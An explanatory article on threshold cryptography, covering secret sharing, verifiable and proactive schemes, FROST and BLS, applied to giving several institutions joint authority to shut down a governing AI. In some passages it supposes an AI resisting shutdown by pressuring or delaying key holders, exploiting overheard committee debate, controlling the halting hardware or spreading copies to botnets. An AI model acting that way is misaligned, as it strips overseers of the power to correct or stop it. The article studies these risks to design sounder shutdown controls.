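# Threshold cryptography for shared authority to shut down an AI

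## What does it mean to require k of n key holders to shut down an AI?

Threshold cryptography methods divide control of a cryptographic key among several parties, so that a fixed number of them must act together before anyone can use it. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, gave one of the field's founding definitions, and later work extended it to joint signing and decryption. The methods are now mature enough for official study, and Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, invited cryptographers to submit designs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some AI safety researchers see a use for these methods in deciding who may switch off a powerful AI system, because a switch controlled by one person or state gives that holder great power over everyone else.

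Suppose an AI system allocates budgets, schedules power stations and applies regulations across several countries. This is a governing AI, meaning a system with wide public authority that people may want to correct or dissolve. The people who live under it appoint nine bodies as key holders, perhaps a mixture of courts, parliaments, international agencies and a scientific academy. Under the founding agreement, a stop order (a signed instruction for the system to halt) is valid only if at least six of the nine have signed it.

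In the usual notation n is the number of key holders and k the number who must agree, so this is a 6-of-9 threshold. Any set of six or more holders is a quorum. Any set of four is a blocking set, because if four withhold their signatures only five remain, one short. In general a blocking set has n−k+1 members. (Notation varies. *Thetacrypt* (2025), a paper on a software service for such schemes, uses t for the largest group that must learn nothing about the key, which makes its quorum t+1.)

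Physical locks can enforce a threshold without a computer. Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens if and only if six or more of them are present. The smallest solution takes 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open. Two different groups of five cannot share that lock, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open everything. There are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. By the same reasoning, the nine bodies would need 126 locks and 56 keys each. That count assumes that every lock must be opened. *Optimal Threshold Padlock Systems* (2020) allows any arrangement of padlocks and needs at most n of them, so nine would be enough. Cryptography enforces a threshold with numbers instead of locks, and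 the holders can use them from different continents.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

In cryptography, a key is a long secret number. Whoever knows it can do something that nobody else can practically do. The procedures that use the key are normally public, and security depends on keeping the number secret.

Encryption uses a key to turn a readable file into one that looks like noise, and only someone with the right key can turn it back. Some systems use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Others let anyone encrypt with a public key but require a private key to decrypt, and a threshold version of these requires at least k of the n key holders to decrypt together. For a governing AI, the obvious file to encrypt is its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a computer needs to run it.

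A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function computes it without a key, turning an input of any length into an output of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one comma in a three-hundred-page order produces a very different hash, and for the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Nine bodies can therefore quickly check that they all have the same text by comparing hashes.

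A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved a particular message. The signer has a private key and a public key, mathematically linked so that nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The signing procedure uses the private key and the message, usually in hashed form, to produce a short number, which is the signature. Because the signature depends on the message, nobody can transfer it to a different document, as they could with an ink signature. A signed shutdown order stays readable unless someone also encrypts it.

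In public-key verification, the verifier runs a checking procedure on the message, the signature and the public key to determine whether the signature is valid. The verifier never handles the private key and gets no information that would let it sign.

In the nine-body case, the hardware that controls the AI stores nine public keys and the number six. Each body that approves a shutdown, such as a parliament or a court, signs the same text, "halt the system at all sites, order 17". The hardware accepts the order once it has counted valid signatures from six different holders. The order number is a nonce, a number used once, so nobody can record an order and send it again later. Separate signatures are the simplest way to build a threshold. In a threshold signature proper, the quorum jointly produces one signature under a shared key.

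The hardware in this arrangement holds no secret, so copying its contents doesn't help an attacker. But an attacker who can change those contents could replace six of the public keys with others, or lower the required number of signatures from six to one, and the hardware would still accept the signatures as valid. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) addresses this by making the register of public keys read-only for the AI system and requiring human signatures for any change to it, though someone still has to install the first register correctly.

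### Deciding, proving and carrying out

Shutting down an AI with the approval of six of nine bodies takes three steps, and a threshold scheme performs only the second. First, six bodies decide that the AI should stop. Cryptography then proves this decision to a machine, which cannot observe it directly. Finally, a machine halts the AI.

Even when the signatures are valid, the process of deciding whether to shut down the AI can go wrong. The bodies that hold the keys have to notice a problem, obtain evidence, debate it and agree, quite possibly while relying on the AI for much of their information. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe one way this can fail. A member of an oversight committee suspects that the system is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those that people intended, and thinks it should be shut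 down. But the member keeps quiet, because the committee might vote the proposal down and the AI, having learned of it, might make any later shutdown harder. Critch and Krueger conclude that such committees need a place to talk that the AI cannot observe, or a guarantee that what it overhears will not affect its behaviour. A 6-of-9 rule provides neither, and it arguably makes the problem worse, since a proposal has to go through at least six institutions before it takes effect.

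Fernandez's design shows what the proof step can achieve. It covers the reverse of a stop order, in which an AI agent has already halted and humans must decide whether it may resume. The system records what it detected, when, and the apparent cause. A human adds a decision with reasons and a scope, then signs the record and the decision together so that nobody can alter either one unnoticed. In the k-of-n version, each signer signs the same text, and a holder who signs twice counts once. Fernandez simulated 2,000 attempts by an attacker who held one captured key when the rule required two signatures, and the verifier accepted none of them. The design already implies this result, so the test checks the code but tells us little about how safe the rule would be among real institutions.

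Fernandez states explicitly that a malicious decision signed with a valid key will still verify. If a thief has the key, the thief's decision will also verify, under the victim's name. The signature does establish that someone with that key approved that exact text, and that the AI did not make up the approval by itself. This matters because no quorum rule would work if the AI could forge orders or deny having received them. But a valid signature does not show that the decision was wise, or even that the approval was freely given.

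An order with six valid signatures has no effect until a device reads it and cuts the power, and an AI that administers its own computers may well control that device. How hard this last step is depends mostly on where the AI runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) judges shutdown to be fairly straightforward, technically, as long as the system stays inside datacentres. Once copies have spread to personal computers or to a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), they run on hardware that doesn't check for signatures, and finding them all could be effectively impossible. The paper says it is unclear whether anyone could shut down such a system at all. The last resorts it lists for research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics across a wide area.

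### Everyone's consent, or anyone's

In a June 2020 research agenda, Critch and Krueger also consider how many stakeholders should have to agree to a shutdown. They discuss a single AI system that serves many stakeholders, and want those stakeholders to have some way to override it when ordinary instructions stop working. They note that a variety of committee structures could authorise a shutdown command. For example, some systems might require the consensus of every overseeing stakeholder, while others might let any stakeholder command a shutdown alone.

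With nine bodies, full consensus is a 9-of-9 rule (k=n). A quorum is all nine, so any single body is a blocking set. Unilateral authority is a 1-of-9 rule (k=1), under which any one body is a quorum and blocking a shutdown order takes all nine. Critch and Krueger do not explore the rules in between, from 2-of-9 to 8-of-9.

Shamir described the same two extremes in a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring every executive to take part in signing each cheque is safe but inconvenient. The usual compromise is to require three signatures, so that a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. Shamir adds that mutual consent sounds ideal for people who distrust one another, but each member's veto can paralyse the group. With a suitable k and n, a large enough majority can act and a large enough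 minority can block it.

A shutdown procedure for a governing AI can fail by allowing a wrongful order or blocking a needed one. A wrongful order has enough signatures but halts an AI that should have kept running. The signatures may come from holders acting freely, holders under threat or thieves who stole their keys. An order is blocked when the AI should stop but too few holders sign, because they refuse, have lost their keys or cannot be reached. Relying on a single key holder creates both risks. Vassilev of NIST told Security Magazine that a person with sole authority can be corrupted, fall ill or go on holiday.

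With nine holders, the threshold settles how many of them each failure takes:

| Threshold | Holders who suffice for a wrongful order | Holders who suffice to block an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-9 | 1 | 9 |
| 3-of-9 | 3 | 7 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 |
| 7-of-9 | 7 | 3 |
| 9-of-9 | 9 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to ten, or n+1 in general. For a given n, each extra signature the rule requires means that one more holder is needed to issue a wrongful order and one fewer to block an order. These numbers count holders and don't measure how likely either outcome is. If three of the nine bodies answer to the same government, that government effectively has a veto under a 7-of-9 rule.

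Shamir favoured the balanced choice, n=2k−1, for storing keys. With nine holders, this means any five can recover the key. It can still be recovered if any four pieces are destroyed, and it stays secret even if an enemy then obtains four of the remaining five. This choice makes sense when losing the key and leaking it are about equally bad. It is much less clear that a wrongful shutdown and a blocked one are equally bad, and people could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

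The more useful an AI is, the more reason there is to fear a wrongful shutdown order. Critch and Krueger warn that if a society depends on a system for its basic functioning, the power to threaten a shutdown is easy to abuse. They would give access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make it revocable if abuse is suspected. They also see this risk as a reason not to build AI systems whose sudden halt would cause widespread harm. If the threshold is low, even stakeholders without malice may stop a system they doubt so often that it becomes useless and nobody wants to share it.

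An AI could prevent its own shutdown by persuading, frightening or merely delaying four of the nine bodies under the 6-of-9 rule, or just one under full consensus. Usual cryptographic practice is little help against this. Brandão and Peralta treat unforgeability as critical for any signature scheme, but they accept designs with "security with abort", in which a malicious participant cannot forge a signature but can make the joint signing fail. That is often tolerable for a payment, because the parties can try again later. In an emergency shutdown, a failed signing may be exactly what the saboteur wants. Brandão and Peralta let submitters argue that availability is critical in a particular use, and the designers of a stop order would have to make that argument.

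A designer could also reverse the default, so that the system stops unless key holders keep signing to let it run, as in proposals for AI chips that need fresh signatures every week. Critch and Krueger's 1-of-9 rule has nearly the same effect, because any one body can halt the AI, so it runs only as long as all nine are willing to let it.

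## How can a key be split so that fewer than k holders learn nothing?

When nine bodies each have their own signing key, hardware can enforce a 6-of-9 rule by counting signatures. Counting doesn't help when there is only one secret to protect, such as the key that decrypts an AI's weights, so the 6-of-9 rule has to be built into how that key is stored.

Secret sharing gives each holder a number called a share. Any k shares determine the key, but fewer than k give no information about it. Cutting the key into pieces is a poor alternative. If six bodies each keep ten digits of a 60-digit key, any five of them know fifty digits and need at most ten billion guesses to find the rest. And if one body loses its piece, the other five have to guess the missing digits to recover the key.

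### Shamir's polynomial

Two points determine a straight line, and three points (with different x-values) determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx². In general, k points determine a polynomial of degree k−1, meaning one whose highest power of x is k−1. Shamir hid the secret in such a polynomial. The dealer, who is whoever sets up the scheme, takes these steps:

1. Pick a prime number p larger than both the secret s and the number of holders n.
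2. Pick k−1 random numbers between 0 and p−1, and use them as the coefficients of a polynomial f whose constant term is s. This makes f(0) equal to s.
3. Privately give holder 1 the value f(1), holder 2 the value f(2), and so on, in each case keeping only the remainder after division by p.

Working with remainders after division by p is called arithmetic modulo p. Because p is prime, the numbers from 0 to p−1 form a finite field, which means that adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing any two of them (except dividing by zero) gives another number in the set. For example, dividing by 8 modulo 97 means multiplying by 85, because 8 × 85 = 680, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.

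Suppose the secret is 42, the prime is 97 and the rule is 3-of-5. The dealer needs two random coefficients and draws 17 and 5, so f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x².

| Holder | Value of f | Share (modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 96 | 96 |
| 3 | 138 | 41 |
| 4 | 190 | 93 |
| 5 | 252 | 58 |

To recover the secret, a quorum uses Lagrange interpolation, a standard formula for the polynomial that passes through given points. The holders only need its value at zero, so each of them multiplies their share by a coefficient and they add up the results. Holder i's coefficient is the product of j/(j−i) over all the other holders j in the quorum. If holders 1, 3 and 5 meet, the coefficients are:

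- holder 1: 3/(3−1) × 5/(5−1) = 15/8, which is 14 modulo 97
- holder 3: 1/(1−3) × 5/(5−3) = −5/4, which is 23 modulo 97
- holder 5: 1/(1−5) × 3/(3−5) = 3/8, which is 61 modulo 97

The sum is 14 × 64 + 23 × 41 + 61 × 58 = 5377. Dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 42, so they recover 42. Holders 2, 3 and 4 would use the coefficients 6, −8 and 3 and get 527, which also leaves a remainder of 42. The coefficients depend only on which holders are present, so nobody needs to keep them secret.

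Each share is at most as long as the secret, and the dealer can add a sixth holder by computing f(6) = 33 without changing anyone else's share. Removing a holder is harder because, as Shamir notes, a share is deleted only when its holder makes it inaccessible to everyone, including themselves.

Blakley, in *Safeguarding Cryptographic Keys*, independently published a geometric scheme in the same year. For a threshold of three, the secret is a point in space and each share is a plane through that point. Three planes in general position meet only at that point, but two meet in a line, and the secret could be anywhere on it. The key should be just one coordinate of the point, since even a single plane rules out most points. A few months earlier, Chaum (1979), in *Computer Systems Established, Maintained, and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups*, had addressed the same underlying problem, describing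 how organisations that distrust one another could build and repair a computer system that all of them trust. Shamir's scheme is somewhat more efficient than Blakley's, and much of the later work builds on it.

### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose holders 1 and 3 pool their shares, 64 and 41. From the recovery formula, they know that the secret is 14 × 64 + 23 × 41 + 61y modulo 97, where y is holder 5's share. This simplifies to 93 + 61y modulo 97. If y is 58, the secret is 42. If y is 59, the secret is 6. As y runs through its 97 possible values, the secret takes each of its 97 possible values exactly once.

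All of these candidates fit the two known shares equally well. The polynomial 6 + 65x + 90x² also gives 64 at x = 1 and 41 at x = 3, and the dealer was exactly as likely to draw the coefficients 65 and 90 as 17 and 5. There are 97² = 9409 possible pairs of coefficients, and for each candidate secret exactly one pair produces the two known shares. The conspirators should therefore give each secret the same odds after they meet as they did before. The argument works for any k, because k−1 shares and a guessed secret make k points, and exactly one polynomial of degree k−1 or less passes through them.

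This is why the guarantee holds against unlimited computing power. An attacker can list all 97 candidates immediately but has no way to tell which is right. Most other cryptography relies on a calculation that would take an attacker too long, so a faster computer or a better algorithm could break it.

The guarantee covers only what the shares reveal, though. If the secret is a key that decrypts a file, an attacker with a copy of the file can try every possible key until one produces something readable. A realistic key has far too many possibilities for any practical computer to try, but that protection comes from the encryption and holds only against attackers with limited computing power. Similarly, an attacker with unlimited computing power could work out a private signing key from the public key, without any shares.

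The proof also requires the dealer to choose the coefficients at random and do the arithmetic modulo p. If the conspirators knew that the first coefficient was 17, their two shares would be enough to recover the secret, 42. If the dealer used ordinary whole numbers with no negative coefficients, holder 1 could tell from a share of 64 that the secret was at most 64.

### When the dealer or a holder cheats

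Shamir's scheme assumes the dealer hands out consistent shares. Suppose the dealer gives holder 5 the number 59 instead of 58. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would still recover 42, but holders 1, 3 and 5 would get 6. Nobody would notice until they needed the key, and even then the first quorum might not know that another would get a different answer. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, points out that having the dealer sign each share does not help, because a dishonest dealer can sign a false one.

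A holder can also cheat. If holder 5 has the correct share but announces 59 at the meeting instead, the others compute the wrong key, 6. Holder 5, who has heard their true shares, can privately compute the real key, 42, and be the only person who knows it.

In verifiable secret sharing, the dealer publishes information that holders can use to check their shares. Feldman's method uses a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, such as raising a fixed number g to a power modulo a large prime. Reversing it is the discrete logarithm problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method on ordinary computers. The function also turns addition into multiplication, since g^(a+b) = g^a × g^b. The dealer publishes g raised to each coefficient of the polynomial, which lets every holder test their share without seeing the coefficients.

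In the example, the dealer could use g = 16 and do the public arithmetic modulo 389. Because 389 is prime and equals 4 × 97 + 1, the powers of 16 repeat every 97 steps, matching the arithmetic of the shares. The dealer raises 16 to each of the coefficients 42, 17 and 5 and publishes the results, 25, 370 and 221. Holder 5 computes 25 × 370⁵ × 221²⁵ modulo 389 and gets 335. Raising 16 to the power of the holder's share, 58, also gives 335, so the share is good. A share of 59 would have given 303. The other holders can run the same test on whatever share holder 5 announces at recovery.

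If a holder complains that their share fails the test, either the dealer or the holder could be lying. If the dealer originally broadcast every share encrypted so that only its recipient could read it, the dealer can answer the complaint by revealing the disputed share. Everyone can then check whether it passes the test and whether it encrypts to the message the dealer sent. That share is no longer secret, but the holders know whom to exclude.

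Feldman's check makes secrecy depend on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve. The public number 25 is 16 raised to the power of the secret, so anyone who can solve that problem can find the secret without any shares. With numbers this small, a pupil could do it by trying all 97 powers. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long to make this search impractical.

*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) restored unconditional secrecy by adding a second random polynomial. Each published number now combines a coefficient of the first polynomial with a random coefficient of the second, so it is compatible with every possible secret. Shares double in length, and the check on the shares, rather than their secrecy, now depends on a computational assumption. A dealer who can solve a particular discrete logarithm problem can hand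 out inconsistent shares that pass the check.

Pedersen proved that no scheme of this kind can avoid both weaknesses if only the dealer sends messages. Suppose a dealer with unlimited computing power couldn't produce inconsistent shares that pass the check. Then any number that passes as holder k's share must give the same secret. So k−1 conspirators with unlimited computing power could search for a number that passes, combine it with their own shares and recover the secret.

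Pedersen's version seems the better choice for a key that must stay secret for decades. Someone attacking Feldman's version can work on the published numbers for as long as the secret matters, whereas a dealer who wants to cheat in Pedersen's version has to solve the discrete logarithm problem before handing out the last share. The advantage disappears for many signing keys, because their public key, which everyone has anyway, is g raised to the power of the private key.

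Neither check can stop a dealer from keeping a copy of the secret, so Pedersen's scheme has no dealer. Each holder picks a random number and shares it verifiably with all the others, and everyone adds up the shares they receive. The totals are shares of a new secret, the sum of all the random numbers, which nobody has seen. The sum is unpredictable as long as at least one participant chose honestly at random and fewer than k of the others conspire.

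### Shares stolen over many years

A 6-of-9 rule gives less protection if a thief has thirty years to collect six shares. Shares in Shamir's basic scheme never expire, so a thief might steal one in a break-in this year and get another from a corrupt official at a different body five years later. Changing the key would make the stolen shares useless, but that can be difficult if the matching public key is built into hardware around the world.

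Shamir had noted that a dealer can replace all the shares without changing the secret by choosing a new polynomial with the same constant term. In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues showed how the holders can do this without a dealer and without reconstructing the secret. Each holder picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero and sends every other holder the polynomial's value at that holder's number. Everyone adds the values they receive to their old share to get their new one, then erases the old share and the messages.

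Suppose the five holders' random polynomials add up to 10x + 3x². The shared polynomial becomes 42 + 27x + 8x², and the shares change from 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58 to 77, 31, 1, 84 and 86. Holders 1, 3 and 5 still recover 42. A thief who took the old shares of holders 1 and 3 and the new share of holder 5 would compute 4 and learn nothing about the real secret. If the secret lasts five years and the holders refresh their shares weekly, the thief has one week, instead of five years, to break into k places.

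A saboteur could destroy the secret during the refresh by contributing a polynomial that isn't zero at zero, so Herzberg and colleagues add Feldman's check to catch this. They also give a way to replace a lost share. If holder 3 loses its share, the other holders disguise theirs with random polynomials that are zero at 3 before sending them. Holder 3 can recover its own share from the disguised shares but learns nothing more, whereas the original shares would let it compute the key.

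These protections hold only if an attacker controls fewer than half of the holders in any one period. An attacker who controls a holder during a refresh counts as controlling it in the periods before and after. With nine holders, the attacker may control at most four, which suits a 5-of-9 rule. Under a 6-of-9 rule, an attacker with five holders would be one share short of the key, but the four honest holders couldn't recover it either. Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016), in *Brief Announcement*, proposed a version for a dishonest majority.

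Herzberg and colleagues also assume a common clock and a broadcast channel that nobody can block, which are strong assumptions if the attacker can slow down the network. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, removed the need for messages to arrive on time. The details of all such protocols warrant some caution, since Nikov, Nikova and Preneel later found attacks on existing refresh schemes and published repairs.

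Key holders will also change over the decades, as states merge and agencies close. Wong and Wing (2001), in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution*, designed a protocol for passing a shared secret to a new group of holders. They found that new holders can't confirm their shares are valid just by checking that each old holder split its share correctly.

Refresh and redistribution both rely on people to erase old shares. Six former key holders who kept their shares from the same period could still recover the key, because neither procedure changes the key.

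### Rules richer than k-of-n

A founding agreement may give some key holders more weight than others, most simply by giving them more shares. In Shamir's example of a company with a threshold of three, the president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. The president can then act alone, and a vice-president needs one other person.

Suppose three civilian and four military bodies share a key to a governing AI. Under their agreement, any four can use the key as long as at least one is civilian. There are 35 ways to pick four bodies from seven, and the civilian requirement excludes only one of them, the four military bodies acting together.

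The dealer can enforce this by writing the secret as a sum, s = a + b modulo p, where b is random. The dealer shares a among all seven bodies with an ordinary 4-of-7 scheme and gives b to each civilian body. If p is 97, s is 42 and b is 71, then a is 68. The four military bodies can recover a, but without b every value of s remains equally likely. The three civilian bodies know b but have only three shares of a, so they learn nothing about s. Any four bodies that include a civilian one can recover a and b and add them. The sum works like a one-time pad, the unbreakable cipher that adds a random number to a message. Blakley (1980) argued in *One time Pads are Key Safegaurding Schemes, not Cryptosystems* that the pad is really a way of splitting a key.

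Under this rule, any four bodies can still block, and so can the three civilian bodies together. The civilian condition is more fragile than the threshold because all three civilian bodies store the same b. If one of them leaks it to the military, the rule becomes a plain 4-of-7.

Weighted shares would also work here, with four shares for each civilian body, three for each military body and a threshold of thirteen. But Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, proved that weights cannot express every reasonable rule. Suppose two countries agree that the parliament and court of either country can recover the key together, but that one body from each country cannot. Each country's two bodies must have enough shares to reach the threshold, so at least one of them must have half the threshold or more. One such body from each country could then recover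 the key together, which the agreement doesn't allow.

Benaloh and Leichter write the rule with "and", "or" and "k of", and split the secret to match. For "and", the dealer splits a number into random numbers that add up to it. For "or", the dealer gives each side the same number, and for "k of", the dealer uses Shamir's scheme. Each resulting number can be split again to handle nested rules. In the two-country case, the dealer splits the secret into random numbers that add up to it for the first country, then splits the same secret into a new set of random numbers for the second.

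*Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret* (Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, 1993), first presented in 1987, had already shown that a scheme exists for every rule in which adding people to a qualified group never disqualifies it. Any sensible rule has this property, because an extra person can always withhold their share. No scheme can therefore enforce a rule such as "any four bodies, provided the army is absent".

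Their method works like the padlock cabinet, but replaces the locks with random numbers that add up to the secret. Under a plain 6-of-9 rule, each holder would keep 56 numbers, one for each key they would carry to the cabinet, while Shamir's scheme gives each holder a single share. Benaloh and Leichter's method often requires far fewer numbers, but they show that for most rules the amount to store still grows impractically fast as the number of holders increases. This is unlikely to be a problem with seven or nine bodies and a rule that fits in a sentence.

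### Using the key puts it in one place

Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but to use the key, somebody normally has to put it back together. The cheque-signing device in Shamir's example company reads three executives' cards, builds a temporary copy of the signing key, signs the cheque and then destroys the copy. While that copy exists, whoever controls the device has the whole key. If they keep a copy, they can sign alone from then on, and their signatures will look the same as a genuine quorum's. Refreshing the shares afterwards won't help, since it leaves the key unchanged.

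If the bodies that oversee a governing AI had to assemble the key that signs stop orders, even a practice shutdown would carry this risk. The risk may be acceptable for a key they need only once, such as one that opens an encrypted backup. It doesn't arise if they want to make something permanently unreadable, because a blocking set can destroy its shares without anyone assembling the key. But a key that signs orders has to work repeatedly. Pedersen (1992) showed in *Distributed Provers and Verifiable Secret Sharing Based on the Discrete Logarithm Problem* that holders can sign with a shared key without compromising their parts of it, so they can reuse the key.

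## How can k holders sign an order without ever assembling the key?

A signing key normally exists whole when somebody creates it and when somebody signs with it. Distributed key generation lets the holders create the key as separate shares. A threshold signature scheme then lets any k of them sign with their shares, so the key never has to exist in one place.

### Creating a key in pieces

Many key generation protocols still follow Pedersen's method, in which each holder picks a random number and the private key is the sum of those numbers. In the 3-of-5 example, the five holders might choose 10, 3, 90, 25 and 11, which add up to 42 modulo 97. Each holder publishes 16 raised to the power of its own number, modulo 389, as Feldman's check requires. Multiplying the five published values modulo 389 gives 25, which is 16 to the power 42. This is the public key, and everyone can compute it without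 learning that the private key is 42.

This is how drand, a network whose members jointly publish random numbers, creates its key. According to drand's *Security Model*, messages must arrive within a known time, clocks must agree to within about a second, and fewer than half of the participants may be malicious. Every participant must also receive the same broadcasts, which drand's software does not strictly guarantee. A malicious member could send different values to two halves of the group and leave them with different public keys. The members would soon notice, because they publish their resulting keys and the network would fail to produce signatures, and they could then start again. The overseers of a governing AI would want to compare keys and make a test signature before anyone built the public key into hardware.

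A holder that is offline during key generation may end up without a share, so an attacker could exclude a particular court or parliament by cutting its connection while the protocol runs. The operators of drand can check the final list of participants and decide whether to repeat the procedure. They also trust one coordinator to collect everyone's public keys honestly beforehand. Nine public bodies could avoid trusting a coordinator by exchanging keys in person.

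### The two rounds of FROST

FROST lets several signers jointly produce a Schnorr signature, an ordinary kind of digital signature. RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), specifies the protocol. The document is informational, so nobody has to follow it, and it does not specify distributed key generation.

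A single signer with private key x and public key Y = g^x makes a Schnorr signature as follows:

1. Pick a random number r, for this signature only, and compute R = g^r.
2. Hash R, Y and the message together to get a number c, called the challenge.
3. Compute z = r + c·x. The signature is the pair (R, z).

The verifier checks that g^z = R × Y^c. The random number r acts as a mask, since anyone who knew it could subtract it from z, divide by c and get the private key. (Cryptographers call r a nonce too, but unlike an order number it has to stay secret.)

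The formula for z is linear in r and x because it uses only addition and multiplication by c, which is public. Shamir's recovery formula is also linear, because x is the sum of each holder's share s multiplied by its public coefficient λ. So each holder can compute r + c·λ·s with its own mask r and share s, and the results add up to the z that the whole key would have produced.

Holders 1, 3 and 5 can try this with the shares from the earlier example. Their masks are 11, 52 and 80. They announce 16 raised to those powers modulo 389, which gives 344, 343 and 348, and the product of these is R = 321. If the hash gives a challenge of 7, the rest of the calculation, modulo 97, is:

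| Holder | Share s | Coefficient λ | λ·s | Mask r | Partial signature r + 7λs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 14 | 23 | 11 | 75 |
| 3 | 41 | 23 | 70 | 52 | 57 |
| 5 | 58 | 61 | 46 | 80 | 14 |

The partial signatures add up to 146, which is 49 modulo 97. A verifier who knows only the public key computes 16⁴⁹ and 321 × 25⁷ modulo 389 and gets 385 both times, so the signature (321, 49) is valid. The holders produced it without anyone computing the private key, 42.

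This simple version has a weakness when several signings run at once. A dishonest holder can wait for the others' announcements, choose its own to suit, and combine the answers from many sessions into a signature on an order that no quorum approved. FROST prevents this by giving each holder two random numbers, d and e:

- **Round one.** Each holder in the quorum publishes g^d and g^e.
- **Round two.** A coordinator sends everyone the order and the full list of published values. Each holder hashes these with its own number to get a binding factor ρ, and returns the partial signature z = d + ρ·e + λ·s·c.

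The mask is now d + ρ·e. The value of ρ changes if anyone changes the order, the list of signers or a published value, so a partial signature made for one session is useless in another. Holders can also carry out round one before there is any order to sign. In an emergency, each would then need to send only one message.

Holders must never reuse a mask. If holder 5 answered a challenge of 8 with the same mask and the same quorum, its partial signature would be 60 instead of 14. Dividing the difference, 46, by the holder's coefficient, 61, gives the holder's share, 58. Many single-signer systems avoid accidental reuse by deriving the mask from the key and the message. *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (Goldberg and Wood, 2022) rules this out because one malicious participant could then recover the key. That participant would request signatures on the same order twice and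 change its own contribution, so that the honest holders answered a new challenge with an old mask.

The finished signature looks like any other Schnorr signature. With the right settings, it also passes the checks for EdDSA, a widely used type of Schnorr signature, so hardware that already verifies EdDSA can accept a quorum's order without new code.

### When a signer cheats or goes silent

The coordinator can catch a false partial signature. Holder 5's public share, 335, follows from the values published during key generation. Its partial signature of 14 is valid because 16¹⁴ and 348 × 335³⁹ both equal 66 modulo 389 (the exponent 39 is 7 × 61 modulo 97). A false partial signature would fail this test and identify its sender, but the session still could not be completed, because the challenge and coefficients depend on who takes part.

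Silence is harder to deal with, since a saboteur who doesn't answer looks like an honest holder with a bad connection. Under a 6-of-9 rule there are 84 possible quorums, and if three of the nine holders are saboteurs, only one quorum excludes all three. A coordinator who picks six holders, waits, and then tries another six could lose hours.

Ruffing, Ronge and colleagues (2022) proposed a remedy in *ROAST*, which runs FROST in overlapping sessions. The coordinator keeps a list of holders who are free to sign and opens a session as soon as the list has six. A holder who answers correctly sends its next round-one values in the same message and goes back on the list. A holder who doesn't answer stays assigned to its unfinished session, so it can't block another. The coordinator permanently excludes any holder who sends a false answer.

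Every stalled session therefore uses up at least one saboteur. Three saboteurs can stall at most three sessions, so the fourth must succeed. In general, ROAST needs at most n−k+1 sessions, and the coordinator never has to decide how long to wait for a reply. The coordinator might be a saboteur, but if four holders each act as coordinator in parallel, at least one is honest. ROAST can't help if four holders refuse to sign, because they are a blocking set.

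### Signing without a meeting

BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, need no mask and so no first round. The signature on a message m is H(m)^x, where H is a hash function whose output belongs to a suitable mathematical group. Each holder sends H(m)^s, where s is its share. Anyone who has k of these can raise each to its coefficient λ and multiply the results to get the signature. In the running example, the exponents combine as 14 × 64 + 23 × 41 + 61 × 58, which again reduces to 42.

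The verifier uses a pairing, a function e of two inputs that lets an exponent move from one input to the other, so that e(a^x, b) = e(a, b^x). In *Beyond Leaderless* (2026), the finished signature σ is valid if e(σ, g) = e(H(m), Y). The verifier checks a partial signature the same way, with the holder's public share in place of Y.

An order could therefore circulate for a week, with each parliament signing after its own vote. Plain multisignature, which counts separate signatures, has the same advantage.

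| | Separate signatures | FROST | Threshold BLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One message from each signer | Two, one of them possible in advance | One message from each signer |
| Size of a 6-of-9 approval | 384 bytes with EdDSA, plus the signers' names | 64 bytes | 48 bytes |
| Machine learns who signed | Yes | No | No |
| A signer sends a false contribution | The machine ignores it | The session fails and the sender is known | The combiner discards it |
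| A signer goes silent | Any other holder can replace it | The session stalls, unless ROAST manages it | Any other holder can replace it |
| A holder leaves | The machine needs a new list of keys | The public key can stay | The public key can stay |

Signature size hardly matters for an order that nine bodies might sign once in ten years. The better argument for a threshold signature is that the holders can change while hardware around the world keeps the same public key. But separate signatures need no joint key generation and leave no shared private key for six conspirators to reconstruct. For a small, stable group of public bodies, separate signatures look like the better default for stop orders, with threshold BLS the next choice if the public key can't change.

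### Who signed?

A threshold signature doesn't show which bodies voted to halt an AI, which people may want to know if the system runs their power stations. With BLS, every quorum produces the same signature on the same order, so even the holders can't work out from it who took part. A FROST coordinator could keep the partial signatures it receives as a record, but they are weak evidence, because any six holders who pool their shares can calculate the other three and could then fake partial signatures from bodies that never approved the order.

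Keeping signers' identities secret can also protect them. A small country's court may hesitate to sign an order that a powerful neighbour opposes if separate signatures would reveal that it signed. An ordinary threshold signature would conceal the court's role, but it would also conceal the members of a corrupt quorum.

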